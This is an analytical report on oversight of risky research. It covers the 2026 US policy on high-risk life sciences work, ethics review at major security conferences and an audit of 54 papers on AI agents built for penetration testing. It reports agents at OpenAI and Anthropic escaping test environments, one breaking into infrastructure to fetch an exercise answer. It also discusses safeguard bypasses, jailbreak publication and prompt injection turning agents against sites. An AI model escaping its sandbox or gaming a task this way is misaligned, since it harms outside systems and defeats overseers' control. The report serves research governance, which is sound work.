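The policy's provisions on publication are weaker. Journals "could consider" reviewing risky manuscripts more strictly. A funder can impose real limits only through the plan the scientist accepts at the outset, which may include warning a journal before submission.

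The national review body was due by October 18, 2026. Agencies had until November 17 to issue guidance to institutions, and several departments had until the same day to produce a list of foreign entities of concern. Institutions have until January 16, 2027 to set up their committees. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects already flagged as potentially dangerous stay on hold until the guidance and the review body exist. In early December there was no sign of the guidance, the list or the body, so the hold has probably continued past the deadlines.

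### What happens to computer-only research

The 2026 policy covers research done entirely on computers, which biologists call "in silico", in one paragraph. If a proposal includes plans to make a dangerous agent that was designed on a computer, the policy applies in full. Butler Snow's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain of Function Research and Restricts Certain*, a law firm's summary, gives the same interpretation. But purely computational research "is not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an entity of concern", even if its purpose is to design new biological agents. A team could therefore use federal money to design a more contagious virus on a computer, as long as it never built the virus.

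Computer-only work that is not prohibited is still subject to oversight. Bioinformatics counts as life sciences research, so a computational biologist who applies for federal money must make the same written statement as a laboratory biologist, and the national body may audit it.

But the project will probably get no outside review before it starts. The national body examines only potential dangerous gain-of-function research, which by definition involves a biological agent, and a genome sequence in a file or a trained model hardly fits that description. Scientists must, however, consider "informational" risks when they assess their projects, and the consequences that count include harm from the knowledge itself (information hazards). The agencies' guidance could use this language to bring some computer-only work under review, though the text alone does not seem to require it.

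The exception for entities of concern covers research in a country of concern, and research elsewhere outside the United States by an institution or individual of concern, largely regardless of what the research might produce. When NIH planned for the 2024 policy, its list of such countries included Cuba, Syria and Venezuela. An American team designing a dangerous virus could therefore keep its grant even if a project on a harmless protein model lost its federal funding because of where a collaborator works.

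The policy also directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to convene a group from several agencies to "monitor advancements" where biology and AI meet, including computer-only research. The policy gives the group no power to examine or stop a project and no deadline for reporting what it finds, so Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) overstates its role in describing it as an oversight body that will review how researchers use AI. Biosafety committees are unlikely to provide that oversight, since the draft rules NIH (2026) proposed for them in August cover biomedical research "in laboratory settings".

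The 2024 policy included voluntary guidance encouraging institutions to oversee computer-only research, regardless of who funded it, if the work could produce models that directly enable someone to design an enhanced pandemic pathogen or a new biological agent or toxin. Under this guidance, the institution would decide whether the research should be done and, if necessary, plan how to share the results and data. The 2026 policy contains no such recommendation.

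At least one institution, the Van Andel Institute for biomedical research in Michigan, turned the suggestion into a rule. Its policy, *Dual Use Research of Concern* (2025), took effect that January. The institute's scientists may do computer-only research on listed pathogens and toxins without permission unless they can reasonably expect one of the nine outcomes listed in the 2024 policy. If they can, they must tell the vice president for research protections which agent and outcome are involved, and wait for approval. The vice president consults the biosafety committee and other experts as needed, aims to answer within 60 days, and can refuse or set conditions, including on publication. Approved projects need a risk plan and yearly reports. Scientists who ignore the rule can lose their jobs.

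This shows that an institution can require approval for work done only on a computer. But a single official makes the decision, and a committee would be less likely to miss a risk that one person overlooks. The rule also depends on a list of known agents and their components, so it could miss software that designs something entirely new, one of the dangers the federal guidance was meant to address.

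### What compliance staff and scientists objected to

Gillum and colleagues studied the people who would have had to carry out the 2024 policy. In October 2024 they brought 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers to Reno, Nevada, for two days, and analysed more than 200,000 words of transcribed discussion. Most participants supported the policy's aims, but many could not tell which experiments it covered. One said that university laboratories alter the host range of ordinary bacteria "all the time", and feared having to review every such project. Another asked who would judge a risk plan, since a plan could consist of the words "do good and be well".

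Participants saw no easy way to define which research needs review. A fixed list of pathogens is clear but implies that everything else is safe, while a general description of danger leaves each institution to decide what it covers. Some predicted that scientists would learn to describe their projects in ways that avoid review. Others worried that risky work would move to places with fewer rules, because the policy applied only where there was federal funding. These were informed predictions from invited participants, made before the policy took effect. They are still relevant to the 2026 policy, which relies even more on general descriptions.

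The government's summary, ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, describes the new policy as "a single, clear standard". Several scientists disagree. In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026), Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, says the policy could prove anything from "too permissive to too restrictive", depending on how agencies apply it. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks its purpose is to discourage all infectious-disease research.

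Microbiologists object mainly to the ban itself. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) expects it to weaken the country's response to outbreaks. An ASM officer told the outlet that the government should pay for safer facilities and training instead. NIH director Jay Bhattacharya has defended the policy on the principle that some research is too risky to pursue. That may well be right for a virus that could start a pandemic, but pausing so many tuberculosis projects is harder to defend because the disease spreads slowly and doctors can treat it.

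### Could AI have a similar list?

The trigger for review is the part of this system most worth copying. A university could ask every AI team whether its project is likely to produce a result on a list of outcomes of concern, even if the project has no human subjects. Committees at German institutions already consider misuse of research outside biology.

The list would have to describe what an outsider could do once the work was public. It might include a jailbreak that works on most current commercial models, a cheap way to permanently remove the safeguards from downloadable models, or an agent that can break into ordinary company networks without human help.

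But attack researchers seek such outcomes on purpose. A project to make a germ resistant to drugs stands out because few biologists have that aim, whereas every jailbreak researcher tries to defeat a safeguard. A list that included defeating a safeguard would cover the entire field, much as "host range" seemed to the compliance staff in Reno to cover routine work with bacteria. An AI list would also need a threshold of seriousness, and reviewers would have to judge seriousness against what is already public. The biology policies include a test of seriousness but no explicit comparison with what is already public.

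Reviewers would also need worked examples, which the Reno participants asked for repeatedly. A funding ban like the one in 2026 would be a mistake in most cases, because developers cannot fix weaknesses that nobody is allowed to look for. The 2024 approach fits attack research better because it weighs benefits and includes a plan for communicating results.

Even a good list would not remove the differences between a virus and a prompt. A virus design does no damage until somebody builds it, which takes skill, equipment and usually an order of synthetic DNA. Governments can put checks at that stage. Nextgov reports that technology executives, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an open letter in June 2026 calling for mandatory screening of such orders. The letter warned that AI may weaken the knowledge barriers that have kept people from getting biological weapons. The need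 to build the virus could therefore become less of a protection, but it still gives the government some reason to exempt computer-only biology. A jailbreak has no laboratory stage, and anyone who copies the prompt can use it at once, so an AI policy with the same exemption would cover almost nothing.

However, defenders can also copy fixes easily. A company can repair a model on its own servers for every customer within days, which nobody can do for the world's immune systems. A short delay before publication can therefore achieve more in AI than in biology, if the company controls the model.

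The threat of losing federal money is effective with biologists because most of them depend on that money, but jailbreak researchers need it much less. A rule covering all AI research at any university with federal computing grants would still apply to a professor who pays for the accounts privately, just as the biology policy applies to privately funded work at institutions that take federal money. Like the Common Rule, such a rule would not cover companies or people working at home.

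A 90-day review is tolerable for a laboratory project that will run for years, but too slow for attack research. The 2026 policy allows a 30-day procedure only for emergencies and work critical to national security. It also requires the government to revisit the policy at least every four years, which would not be nearly often enough for an AI list.

### The example study, with and without biology questions

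The policy does not apply to the hypothetical jailbreak study because the study is not life sciences research. It involves no living organisms or biological agents, and none of its funding is for biology. The team therefore signs no statement, no committee sees the plan, and nobody asks about the release of the code and prompts. This would be true even if the university's biologists received large federal grants.

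If the team tests the jailbreak by asking the models how to make a dangerous virus more contagious, the work might count as life sciences research, since the definition covers every method of studying viruses. It might instead count as language model research that happens to use questions about viruses. The agencies would have to decide. The case for treating it as life sciences research is stronger if virologists on the team judge whether the answers would work.

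Even if the study does count as life sciences research, the policy probably requires very little. If the university takes federal life sciences money, it would have to check the study against the definitions. The team would have to make a written statement only if it applied for such money itself. Since the team works with text and handles no virus, the study would almost certainly not be classed as dangerous gain-of-function research. The team could then publish the jailbreak, although it might help a stranger get the same answers. If the study had federal funding and counted as life sciences research, having a partner at a listed foreign institution would make it ineligible. A plan to test the models' advice on a real virus would also bring the study under the full policy, and probably under the ban.

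The Van Andel Institute's definition of computer-only research includes work done with AI, and the virus could easily be on the institute's list. If the same team worked there and had reason to expect answers that would make the virus more contagious, it would arguably need the vice president's approval before putting the questions to the models, and the approval could limit what the team published.

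## Ethics committees at the main computer security conferences

If a jailbreak study involves no human subjects and no biology, nobody outside the research team has to look at its ethics until the team tries to publish it. In computer science, publishing usually means submitting a paper to a conference, since conferences choose and publish papers much as journals do in other fields.

The four leading computer security conferences are the USENIX Security Symposium, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) and the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS). All four accept papers on attacks against AI systems. Their organisers set out the rules in a yearly call for papers, a programme committee of researchers reviews the submissions, and programme chairs make the final decisions.

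### The Menlo Report

The field's main ethical guide, the Menlo Report of 2012, and its 2013 companion volume grew out of a debate about botnets, which are networks of infected computers that criminals control remotely. Around 2009, researchers disagreed over whether it was acceptable to infiltrate a botnet to study it, since the infected machines belonged to people who knew nothing about the criminals or the researchers.

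The Menlo Report adapts the Belmont Report, a statement of principles for biomedical research from the 1970s, to computing. It has four principles:

1. Respect for Persons: get informed consent and protect vulnerable people.
2. Beneficence: weigh risks against benefits, reduce harm and keep personal data confidential.
3. Justice: share the burdens and benefits of research fairly.
4. Respect for Law and Public Interest: comply with the law and answer publicly for the work.

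The companion volume to the Menlo Report argues that computing research needs its own ethics guide because it moves faster than medical research, works on a much larger scale and can harm people who are not its subjects. A reviewer who follows the Menlo Report can therefore consider bystanders and later victims of misuse, whom an IRB would normally leave out.

The principles are less useful for reaching a decision. Consent has little meaning for a jailbreak, because nobody knows who the later victims will be. Beneficence requires a reviewer to compare how much the work helps defenders with how much it helps criminals, and there is no agreed way to measure either.

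Nobody has to follow the Menlo Report, and for years few conferences mentioned it. IEEE S&P was the first of the four to cite it in a call for papers, in 2022. *Ethics in Computer Security Research* (Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) reports that the US Department of Homeland Security has since marked the report as archived and named no replacement. IEEE S&P and NDSS still recommend the Menlo Report in their 2027 calls for papers.

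### From one sentence to a committee

In *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026), Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues traced how the four conferences came to review ethics. They analysed 99 calls for papers, the oldest from 1998, 37 review forms and 12 messages from programme chairs, and interviewed 20 researchers between April 2025 and January 2026. Ten were senior people who had chaired a committee or part of a conference, and most of the other ten were doctoral students. The documents are good evidence of when the rules changed, but the interviews are weaker evidence of what the field thinks, because people who agree to talk about ethics for an hour probably care about it more than their colleagues do.

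In the 2000s, the conferences were small enough for a programme committee to discuss every submission in one room, and members raised ethical worries there. USENIX Security included one sentence on ethics in its call for papers in 2013. NDSS followed in 2015, and IEEE S&P and CCS in 2017.

The Linux kernel study then showed that conferences could not leave such worries to IRBs. According to Sri Ramulu and colleagues, the researchers were advised during peer review to contact their IRB, but the board found that the study involved no human subjects. Nine of the 20 people Hantke and colleagues interviewed named the study as a reason for the stricter rules that followed, though one senior researcher thought it had only sped up a change already under way. The old informal method also no longer suited the conferences, whose submissions have more than doubled since 2020.

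IEEE S&P and USENIX Security set up research ethics committees (RECs) in 2022. USENIX's first committee was an informal group of 15 experienced reviewers whom the chairs asked to look at difficult cases. NDSS now has a similar body called the Ethics Review Board.

In 2025, USENIX Security became the first of the four to require an ethics section in every paper. Its *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* had announced new guidelines and an extra page for the section, but many authors missed the change. Hantke and colleagues report that the conference rejected over 20% of papers in its first submission cycle that year, mainly because the section was missing. They presumably mean rejections without a full review, since conferences of this rank reject most submissions anyway. The figure is a poor measure of how much dangerous research there was, because harmless papers could also be rejected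 for omitting the section.

IEEE S&P's call for the following year, *IEEE Security and Privacy Symposium 2026*, also required a section, but authors with nothing to report could write "None".

### How a committee handles a paper

Committee chairs described the usual procedure to Hantke and colleagues:

1. A reviewer who sees an ethical problem flags the paper on the review form.
2. One or two members of the ethics committee read the paper and assess how the authors dealt with the problem.
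3. The members question the authors through the submission website, without either side learning the other's name. The authors can explain their reasoning or correct an oversight, for example by notifying a company they had not contacted.
4. The committee makes a recommendation, which may be to reject the paper.
5. The programme chairs decide.

An ethics committee sees a paper only if a reviewer flags it, and a reviewer concentrating on whether an attack works may not think about who else could use it. One interviewee suggested that committees also check a random sample of unflagged papers. This would take some extra work, but it would let committees estimate how much reviewers miss.

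The ethics committee members come from the programme committee, so they can judge what most IRBs cannot, such as whether an attack is new and whether a company could fix the flaw. Few of them have training in ethics. USENIX Security brought philosophers onto its committee in 2025 and paired them with technical members. Interviewees told Hantke and colleagues that this had worked well, and they rated including outside ethics experts 4.6 out of 5 as a possible reform.

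The chairs can also accept a controversial paper and print a statement about its ethics on the first page. The organisers of another conference did this in 2015 with Encore, a study that measured internet censorship through the browsers of ordinary web users, some of them in countries with repressive governments. Some interviewees saw such statements as a useful warning to others. Others thought researchers would learn from them that good results excuse bad methods, and pointed out that the copies authors post elsewhere often lack the statement. A statement on a jailbreak paper would not stop people from using the prompts.

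Outsiders learn little about these decisions because submissions are confidential, and normally only the authors learn why a paper was rejected. IEEE S&P prints each accepted paper with a short review listing the committee's remaining concerns, which could include ethical ones. Hantke and colleagues recommend publishing anonymised rejection decisions so that researchers can see where the limits are. Some senior interviewees were wary of recording ethics discussions at all, because the discussions can include admissions, for example of a minor but deliberate breach of the law.

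ACM CCS has no central ethics committee. It is divided into tracks that run as separate small conferences, and the chairs of each track handle ethical problems in their own subject. CCS listed ten tracks for 2026, including one on the security and privacy of machine learning, which has three chairs. A jailbreak paper therefore goes to people who know the subject well, but the same people judge both its scientific value and its ethics, and standards may differ between tracks.

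### The rules for 2026 and 2027

USENIX had the most detailed rules for 2026, which were based on a stakeholder analysis. Authors had to list everyone their research could affect, including companies, society at large and the research team, and describe how the experiment and its publication could affect each of them. They also had to report what they had done to reduce the harms, which harms remained, and why they decided both to do the research and to publish it. Few other review procedures make authors consider the harms of the experiment and the harms of publication separately.

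USENIX only encouraged stakeholder analysis in its 2025 guidelines. For 2026, authors who preferred another method had to justify their choice. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) responded to the new requirement and suggested that authors often neglect ethics because they are unaware of what their work could lead to.

IEEE S&P, NDSS and ACM CCS asked for less than USENIX. The table compares the rules of all four, with those for ACM CCS taken from its *Call for Papers*.

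| Requirement in 2026 | USENIX Security | IEEE S&P | NDSS | ACM CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics section | Required in every paper | Required in every paper, but may say "None" | Optional | Required if the paper raises ethical concerns |
| Stakeholder analysis | Required, unless authors justify another method | No | No | Not in the call itself, but CCS follows the USENIX policy for details |
| Weighing of harms | Authors explain the decisions to do and to publish the research, for example by weighing harms against benefits | No general rule | No explicit weighing, but authors must anticipate harm from the research and its publication | Authors discuss risks and benefits |
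| Mitigation | Authors list the steps taken and the harms that remain | Required for vulnerabilities, sensitive data and people at risk | Authors must address possible harm | Authors describe steps to reduce harm |
| Misuse by others | Authors should consider harmful uses from the choice of project onwards | No separate rule | Only as part of harm from publication | Through the USENIX policy |
| Ethics board approval | Not a substitute for the authors' own analysis | Authors report approval or a waiver for research on people, where applicable | Authors report any review; an exemption may not be enough | Neither strictly necessary nor always sufficient |
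| Disclosure to the maker | As soon as authors find the flaw, unless they have strong reasons to wait | By the deadline for replying to reviews, with rare exceptions | Authors report or discuss a plan for serious flaws | An example of reducing harm; details in the USENIX policy |

All four conferences recognise that ethics review covers more than human subjects. USENIX tells authors that IRBs are not expected to understand computer security research well, so these conferences give little weight to an IRB letter saying that a study needs no review.

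The USENIX guidelines also come closest to describing an ordinary jailbreak study, because they cover experiments on online services for models the public cannot download. Researchers must consider the costs to the company and any effect on its other customers, and look for ways to scale the experiment down. If they break the terms of service, they must at least have assessed the risk to themselves and concluded that the breach was appropriate, though they may leave the details out of the paper.

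Rules on open science, by contrast, favour disclosure. USENIX and CCS expect authors to share the code and data behind their results, so that reviewers can check them and other researchers can build on them. For an attack paper, that can mean publishing a working attack. Both conferences allow authors to withhold material that people could misuse before defences are in place, but they have to give reasons.

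USENIX has dropped the compulsory ethics section for 2027 and only strongly encourages one. Reviewers will still assess the ethics of every submission, and the chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds. The organisers expect most papers to need little ethical analysis and want to save the effort for work with new or substantial risks.

IEEE S&P has gone in the opposite direction. Every author must fill in an ethics field when registering a paper for 2027, and the organisers encourage those who write "None" to explain how they reached that conclusion. Authors who develop new tools, including new kinds of attack, should now discuss in detail whether and how others could use them for harm. A separate new passage covers experiments on systems that others own. Both additions suit attack research on AI. NDSS has kept its rules, including the optional section.

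### How papers discussed ethics before the sections became compulsory

Sri Ramulu and colleagues examined all 1,154 papers that the four conferences published in 2024, the last year before any of them required an ethics section. Three researchers coded each paper by hand for whether it discussed ethics and which Menlo principles it touched on. The team also interviewed 24 security researchers, some of whom had served as reviewers, ethics committee members or programme chairs.

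Of the 1,154 papers, 839 did not discuss ethics. Most of those contained theory, proofs or designs for safer systems, which makes the omission less alarming. Of the 116 papers on studies with human subjects, 102 discussed ethics, compared with only about one in five of the other papers. Researchers evidently still treated ethics mainly as a matter of human subjects, although the conferences had been asking for more than that.

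Technical papers that discussed ethics mostly described how the researchers had told a company about a flaw. While 257 papers mentioned disclosure, only 159 weighed risks against benefits or tried to reduce the risks, and some of those did so in a single sentence stating that the benefits were greater. Only 36 named the Menlo Report.

Disclosure is easy to report because it involves a date, a recipient and a reply. It is much harder to establish whether publishing an attack leaves the world better off, so it is not surprising that authors wrote less about this. But it is the most important question for flaws that no company can repair, such as those in models people have already downloaded.

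The interviews help explain the uneven reporting. Researchers wanted to behave ethically but disagreed about which values mattered and how to apply them. Most weighed harm against benefit, and one argued that avoiding a little harm could be unethical if the research would do a lot of good. Sri Ramulu and colleagues point out that authors often discuss ethics at length among themselves but put little of that discussion in the paper. Their counts therefore measure what authors wrote, which may be less than they considered. The counts also leave out every study that a conference rejected or that researchers abandoned for ethical reasons.

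### Review after the experiment

The most serious objection to conference ethics committees is that they review a study only after it is finished, too late to prevent harm from the experiment.

Three junior researchers told Hantke and colleagues that they would like to consult a committee while planning a study. At least four senior researchers thought this unworkable because committees already struggle to find enough reviewers. Two recalled an earlier service for authors with ethical questions, which closed because few people used it. One explanation was that researchers whose studies most need advice often have not noticed a problem. If so, a voluntary service will mostly attract people who are already careful.

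The organisers also answer that rejecting papers deters unethical research. A former programme chair argued that researchers inclined to behave unethically have no incentive to stop if conferences never reject anyone for it. USENIX explicitly classes it as unethical to foresee a harm, go ahead anyway and then write about how to avoid it next time. The threat of rejection probably deters academics who need these publications for their careers, but it doesn't prevent honest mistakes, such as the one the Linux researchers seem to have made. Some researchers have therefore proposed ethics review before a project starts.

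The objection is weaker for harm from publication, because the committee may read the paper while the attack is still private. But USENIX and IEEE S&P let authors post their papers online during the review, and NDSS discourages this without forbidding it, so a jailbreak and its prompts can be public for months before a committee member reads them. Rejecting the paper at that point would not remove the copies. The disclosure rules offer some protection, since a team that posted a working attack before telling the company would have trouble defending that to a committee.

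### Different rules at different conferences

Half of the people Hantke and colleagues interviewed complained that a conference's ethics guidelines change from year to year. One interviewee had seen one of the four conferences reject a paper on ethical grounds and another accept it.

Interviewees liked the idea of a single ethics committee for all four conferences, rating it 4 out of 5, but several doubted that it could work. The conferences have tight schedules and separate managements, and it is unclear who would pay for the committee or answer for its decisions. Some suggested a shared body that would set general principles and leave the review of individual papers to each conference. Hantke and colleagues support such a body and have started a public wiki to collect existing policies.

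Some conferences' ethics rules are already converging. CCS refers authors to the USENIX policy, and a smaller conference, Financial Cryptography and Data Security, took or adapted its 2027 ethics rules from IEEE S&P.

Two interviewees were not very worried about rejected papers appearing elsewhere, because work in lesser venues has little impact and does not help a career. That may be true of academic influence, but academic influence is a poor measure of danger. A fraudster can get a working jailbreak from a free preprint as easily as from a paper at a famous conference.

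### Compliance on paper

A compulsory section can also become a formality. Two junior researchers said they copied wording from other papers or had a language model write the section. A senior researcher compared the rule to strict password policies, which led people to choose weaker passwords and reuse them. One programme chair said almost everyone hated the new requirement, mainly because papers were rejected over formalities. Researchers in areas such as cryptography often did not know what to write.

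The organisers' main defence was that the papers with the worst problems tend to come from authors who do not realise that ethics applies to them, so a voluntary section would not reach them. USENIX also argued that ethics should matter to some extent in every submission because the conference is about practical applications. The section takes little work for a harmless paper, where a few sentences are enough. One senior researcher expected the copied text to disappear as authors got used to the rule and reviewers commented on poor sections.

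More than half of the interviewees said that writing an ethics section helped them reflect on their research, and one said they had thought more about ethics for USENIX Security 2025 than for any other conference. These self-reports from a small group are some evidence that the rule made people think, but nobody has shown that compulsory sections led to safer experiments or more careful publication.

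Hantke and colleagues still recommend an ethics section in every paper, with a short checklist so that researchers whose work is clearly harmless can skip the full discussion. This seems better than what USENIX chose for 2027. Researchers who attack commercial models will probably keep writing about ethics, because reviewers expect it of them. Authors who see no problem are the most likely to leave the section out, and a reviewer will then have to notice any problem they missed.

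### The example study at a conference

These conferences are the first bodies discussed so far that would routinely review the hypothetical jailbreak study, because submitting a paper is enough to start a review. The reviewers would know the subject, and at least one would probably flag the paper because the team has not told the companies about the jailbreak.

Under the 2026 rules at USENIX Security, the team should have notified the companies as soon as it found the jailbreak. The conference could reject the paper if the team had no convincing reason for the delay. IEEE S&P would give the team until the deadline for replying to reviews to notify the companies, which in the second cycle for 2026 came about three months after submission. If its reviewers considered the jailbreak a serious flaw at all, NDSS might accept a plan to disclose it. At CCS, the chairs of the machine learning track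 would handle the matter and could consult the USENIX policy.

*ADVERSA* argues that its jailbreaks exposed nothing new, but this team would find it hard to make the same argument to the ethics committee. These conferences require papers to offer something new, so the team has to persuade reviewers that its general method, which works on several companies' models, is an advance.

A committee would have fewer questions about the experiment, because it could not affect anyone else's systems. Members might ask about the terms of service, the cost to the companies and how the researchers coped with unpleasant output, but these questions should be easy to answer well.

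Whether the team would release the code and prompts is harder to predict. The rules would let the team withhold them, and a careful committee would probably suggest waiting until the companies had fixed the flaw. It might also ask whether other researchers need every prompt to check the result. But none of the four conferences has a firm rule against publishing a working jailbreak after disclosure, and reviewers who value open science may want everything released. Most likely, the team would notify the companies, add a page on ethics and get the paper accepted, with some or all of the prompts online.

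If the committee insisted on keeping the prompts private, the chairs could reject the paper or accept it only on that condition. The team could then post everything on its own website the same day.

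## An audit of 54 papers on AI agents built to attack

Conference rules for 2026 ask authors to consider how others could misuse their work. Papers on AI agents for penetration testing show how far authors did this before those rules existed. In penetration testing, the owner of a computer system has someone break into it to find its weak points. The agents use a language model instead of a human hacker, and the same agent can attack a system whose owner never agreed to it.

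Happe and Cito (2025), in *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security*, examined how researchers in this field write about ethics and justify their work. Their follow-up, *Recognition Without Mitigation*, extends the study to 54 papers from 2023 to 2026. Every paper presents an agent for penetration testing, so the audit excludes papers that only jailbreak a chatbot. Happe and Cito build such agents themselves, and five of the 54 papers are their own.

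The audit scored each paper on eleven dimensions, covering how the researchers ran the experiment, what they wrote about misuse, what they released and whom they told. The main results follow.

| What the paper reports | Papers (of 54) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Protection of the researchers' own laboratory | 49 | 91% |
| Recognition that others could misuse the agent | 31 | 57% |
| Release of the code | 21 | 39% |
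| An ethics section with its own title | 20 | 37% |
| A concrete countermeasure against misuse | 8 | 15% |
| Harms weighed and a decision stated | 4 | 7% |

At least 23 papers therefore recognise that someone could misuse the agent but describe nothing concrete to prevent it.

Protecting the laboratory usually takes little extra effort. *AutoAttacker* (2024), for example, describes an agent that worked inside a virtual network with no internet connection, which a researcher would want anyway to get clean results. Isolation can fail, though. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) describes incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in which agents broke out of their test environments and got into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's agent was supposed to solve a hacking exercise but instead broke into the infrastructure behind it to fetch the answer.

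The share of agent papers with a titled ethics section is above the norm for the field, though it looks low. Sri Ramulu and colleagues examined 1,154 security papers from 2024 and found such a section in 270, or 23%. The comparison makes the agent papers look somewhat better than it should, because many of the other papers were theoretical and had less to discuss.

According to Happe and colleagues, authors in this field mostly say that they want to prepare defenders, and they often add that their prototype is too weak to help real attackers. Even if that is true at publication, anyone can later put a better language model into the agent's scaffold, which is the program around the model. The success rate of Cochise, a prototype by Happe and Cito, rose by a factor of 16 to 25 with models released around the end of 2025. An ethics statement that relies on the prototype's weakness can therefore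 be out of date within a year, while the code is still online.

### Safeguard bypasses that went unreported

Commercial models often refuse to help with hacking, so researchers may have to bypass a model's safeguards before their agent can attack even a practice network. Nine of the 54 papers report bypassing safeguards but do not mention telling the model's provider.

Only three of the 54 papers mention contact with providers. One is *Incalmo* (2025), which presents an agent that reached valuable data in 37 of 40 test networks. Each successful attack took less than an hour and cost at most $15. Although there was no single fault to repair, the *Incalmo* team sent its results to leading model companies so that they could watch for this kind of use and build safeguards if they wished.

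The silence of the nine papers may be innocent. Some agent researchers may have reasoned, as in *ADVERSA*, that their method was already well known. But *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) tested only publicly available jailbreaks, and the researchers still sent their findings to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, among others. Such reports can be useful because a company may know that a jailbreak exists without knowing that it still works on its newest model.

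People building an attack agent may also simply not realize that getting past the safeguards is a finding others would want to hear about. To them it is preparation, like installing software.

### Who had an ethics review

Happe and Cito also checked which papers ethics review applied to, so that they would not fault researchers for lacking an approval they did not need. They counted contact over the public internet as a reason for review. This goes further than the Common Rule, under which a stranger's server is not a human subject. The broader criterion makes sense for attack agents, because every machine an agent can reach outside the laboratory belongs to someone who has usually not agreed to take part in the research.

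Only one of the 54 papers, *AutoAttacker*, mentions any screening. Before the project began, its researchers took the goals and study design to their institution's "Responsible AI board", which included people from the IRB, ethics and security groups. The project did not need formal IRB approval because it had no human subjects. The ethics representatives allowed it because the institution needed to know whether language models could attack networks like its own. The security representatives examined and approved the isolated test network.

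This comes close to the review that most attack research lacks, because people with the right expertise examined a study without human subjects before it started, and their permission mattered. But the study could hardly have affected outsiders, since its agent had no internet access. Most of the remaining risk lay in publication, and *AutoAttacker* describes approval of the experiment but doesn't mention a decision about publishing it. The approval was also based on the institution's own need to know, which is different from the interests of people whom a copy of the agent might attack.

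A single mention in 54 papers is not very unusual. Of the 2024 papers that Sri Ramulu and colleagues examined, 1,038 had no human subjects, and 52 of those (5%) mentioned approval by a review board. At that rate, we would expect two or three mentions among the agent papers.

### A more generous count

The gap between the share of papers that recognise misuse and the share that act to reduce it depends heavily on what counts as reducing it. Under Happe and Cito's most charitable assumptions, 96% of the papers recognise misuse and 70% act to reduce it, compared with 57% and 15% under the strict ones.

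In 27 of the 38 papers that make up the 70%, the researchers withheld their material, and in the other 11 they released it with advice. In the remaining 16 papers, they released code or prompts with neither precaution. On this reading, only two of the 54 papers fail to recognise misuse, so at least 14 teams knew that others might misuse their work and released it anyway with no reported precaution. This reduces the gap from 23 papers to 14.

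So the strict figures do not show that 85% of these researchers were careless. Thirty papers change category depending on whether withholding code and giving advice count as precautions. Withholding code probably should count, because criminals cannot copy private code, even if the team kept it private only because it was unfinished or an employer owned it. Advice is a much weaker precaution, because a criminal can ignore it. If we counted withholding but not advice, at least half of the papers would still get credit.

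The smaller gap is more worrying because it involves teams that put working material online. Some may have had good reasons, such as letting defenders test their own networks, but readers can rarely tell because only four papers weigh the harms and state a decision.

### What silence in a paper can mean

Like the counts from the four security conferences, the audit covers only what researchers wrote down. A team might have emailed a provider or discussed the project with a security officer, then left this out of the paper for lack of space. Sri Ramulu and colleagues interviewed a researcher who said that reviewers can tell whether a paper addresses ethical issues but not whether the research was ethical. The audit also can't include studies that researchers decided against for ethical reasons. Another interviewee had wanted to replicate sophisticated cyberattacks but found it hard to see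 how to do so ethically on a university network.

*Ethical Testing in the Real World* (2020), an earlier review of physical-world attacks on machine learning, found the same problem. None of the studies it covered discussed consent procedures or formal approval. In one, researchers pointed infrared diodes at a person's face and kept the number of volunteers small because of possible medical risks. The review acknowledged that some researchers might have tested only themselves or their friends, and so not thought of anyone as a participant, but still considered it unethical to make general claims about real-world use without consulting an IRB.

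A paper's failure to mention a precaution is therefore weak evidence that nobody took it. Such omissions are better evidence about the field, because newcomers can't learn a precaution from published work if nobody writes it down.

Another limitation is that one author did most of the coding, which required judgment about when a remark about misuse amounts to recognition and when a precaution is concrete. Checks can catch slips, but they cannot settle those judgments. Sri Ramulu and colleagues had two people independently code the first 460 papers, then one person per paper, and the lead author spot-checked a tenth of the total. With 54 papers, judging five differently moves a result by nine percentage points. That could change the figure for countermeasures a good deal, though it would not close a gap of 23 papers.

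Most of the papers also predate the 2026 conference rules, so the audit provides little evidence about whether those rules work. It is more useful as a baseline for a later audit.

The results also do not carry over directly to jailbreak studies. A chatbot that only returns text cannot break into a hospital's network, so the laboratory protections in 91% of the papers have no real counterpart there. A jailbreak also gives the provider something specific to fix, whereas an attack agent is a general tool, so jailbreak researchers have, if anything, less excuse for not reporting what they find.

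### Would compulsory statements close the gap?

Happe and Cito argue that requiring documentation may not close the gap between acknowledging misuse and acting on it. Their results make this plausible, since many authors already write that others could misuse their agent but do nothing concrete about it. A rule that every paper must discuss misuse would lead more authors to discuss it, but might not lead more of them to act.

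The argument applies best to rules that a few sentences can satisfy. The 2026 rules at USENIX Security asked for more, including a justification for publishing. Only four of the 54 papers contain anything like such a justification. An author who has to defend releasing attack code may reconsider, and the reviewer has a stated reason to dispute. But this works only if someone is prepared to reject a paper whose reasons are poor. Otherwise the author can report that there are no countermeasures and still comply.

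### Why attack agents are hard to judge in advance

Happe and colleagues explain in the companion paper why even a conscientious author or reviewer would struggle. Older hacking tools did a known set of things to a target the operator chose, and the people using them had some training. With agents, the actions, the target and the user's level of training are all unpredictable.

- Their behaviour varies from one run to the next, and the explanation a model gives for an action may be made up afterwards.
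- Their impact is open-ended, because they pursue a general goal with many tools. A web page with hidden instructions might even turn an agent against another site.
- Their users could be almost anyone, since running one takes far less skill than hacking by hand.

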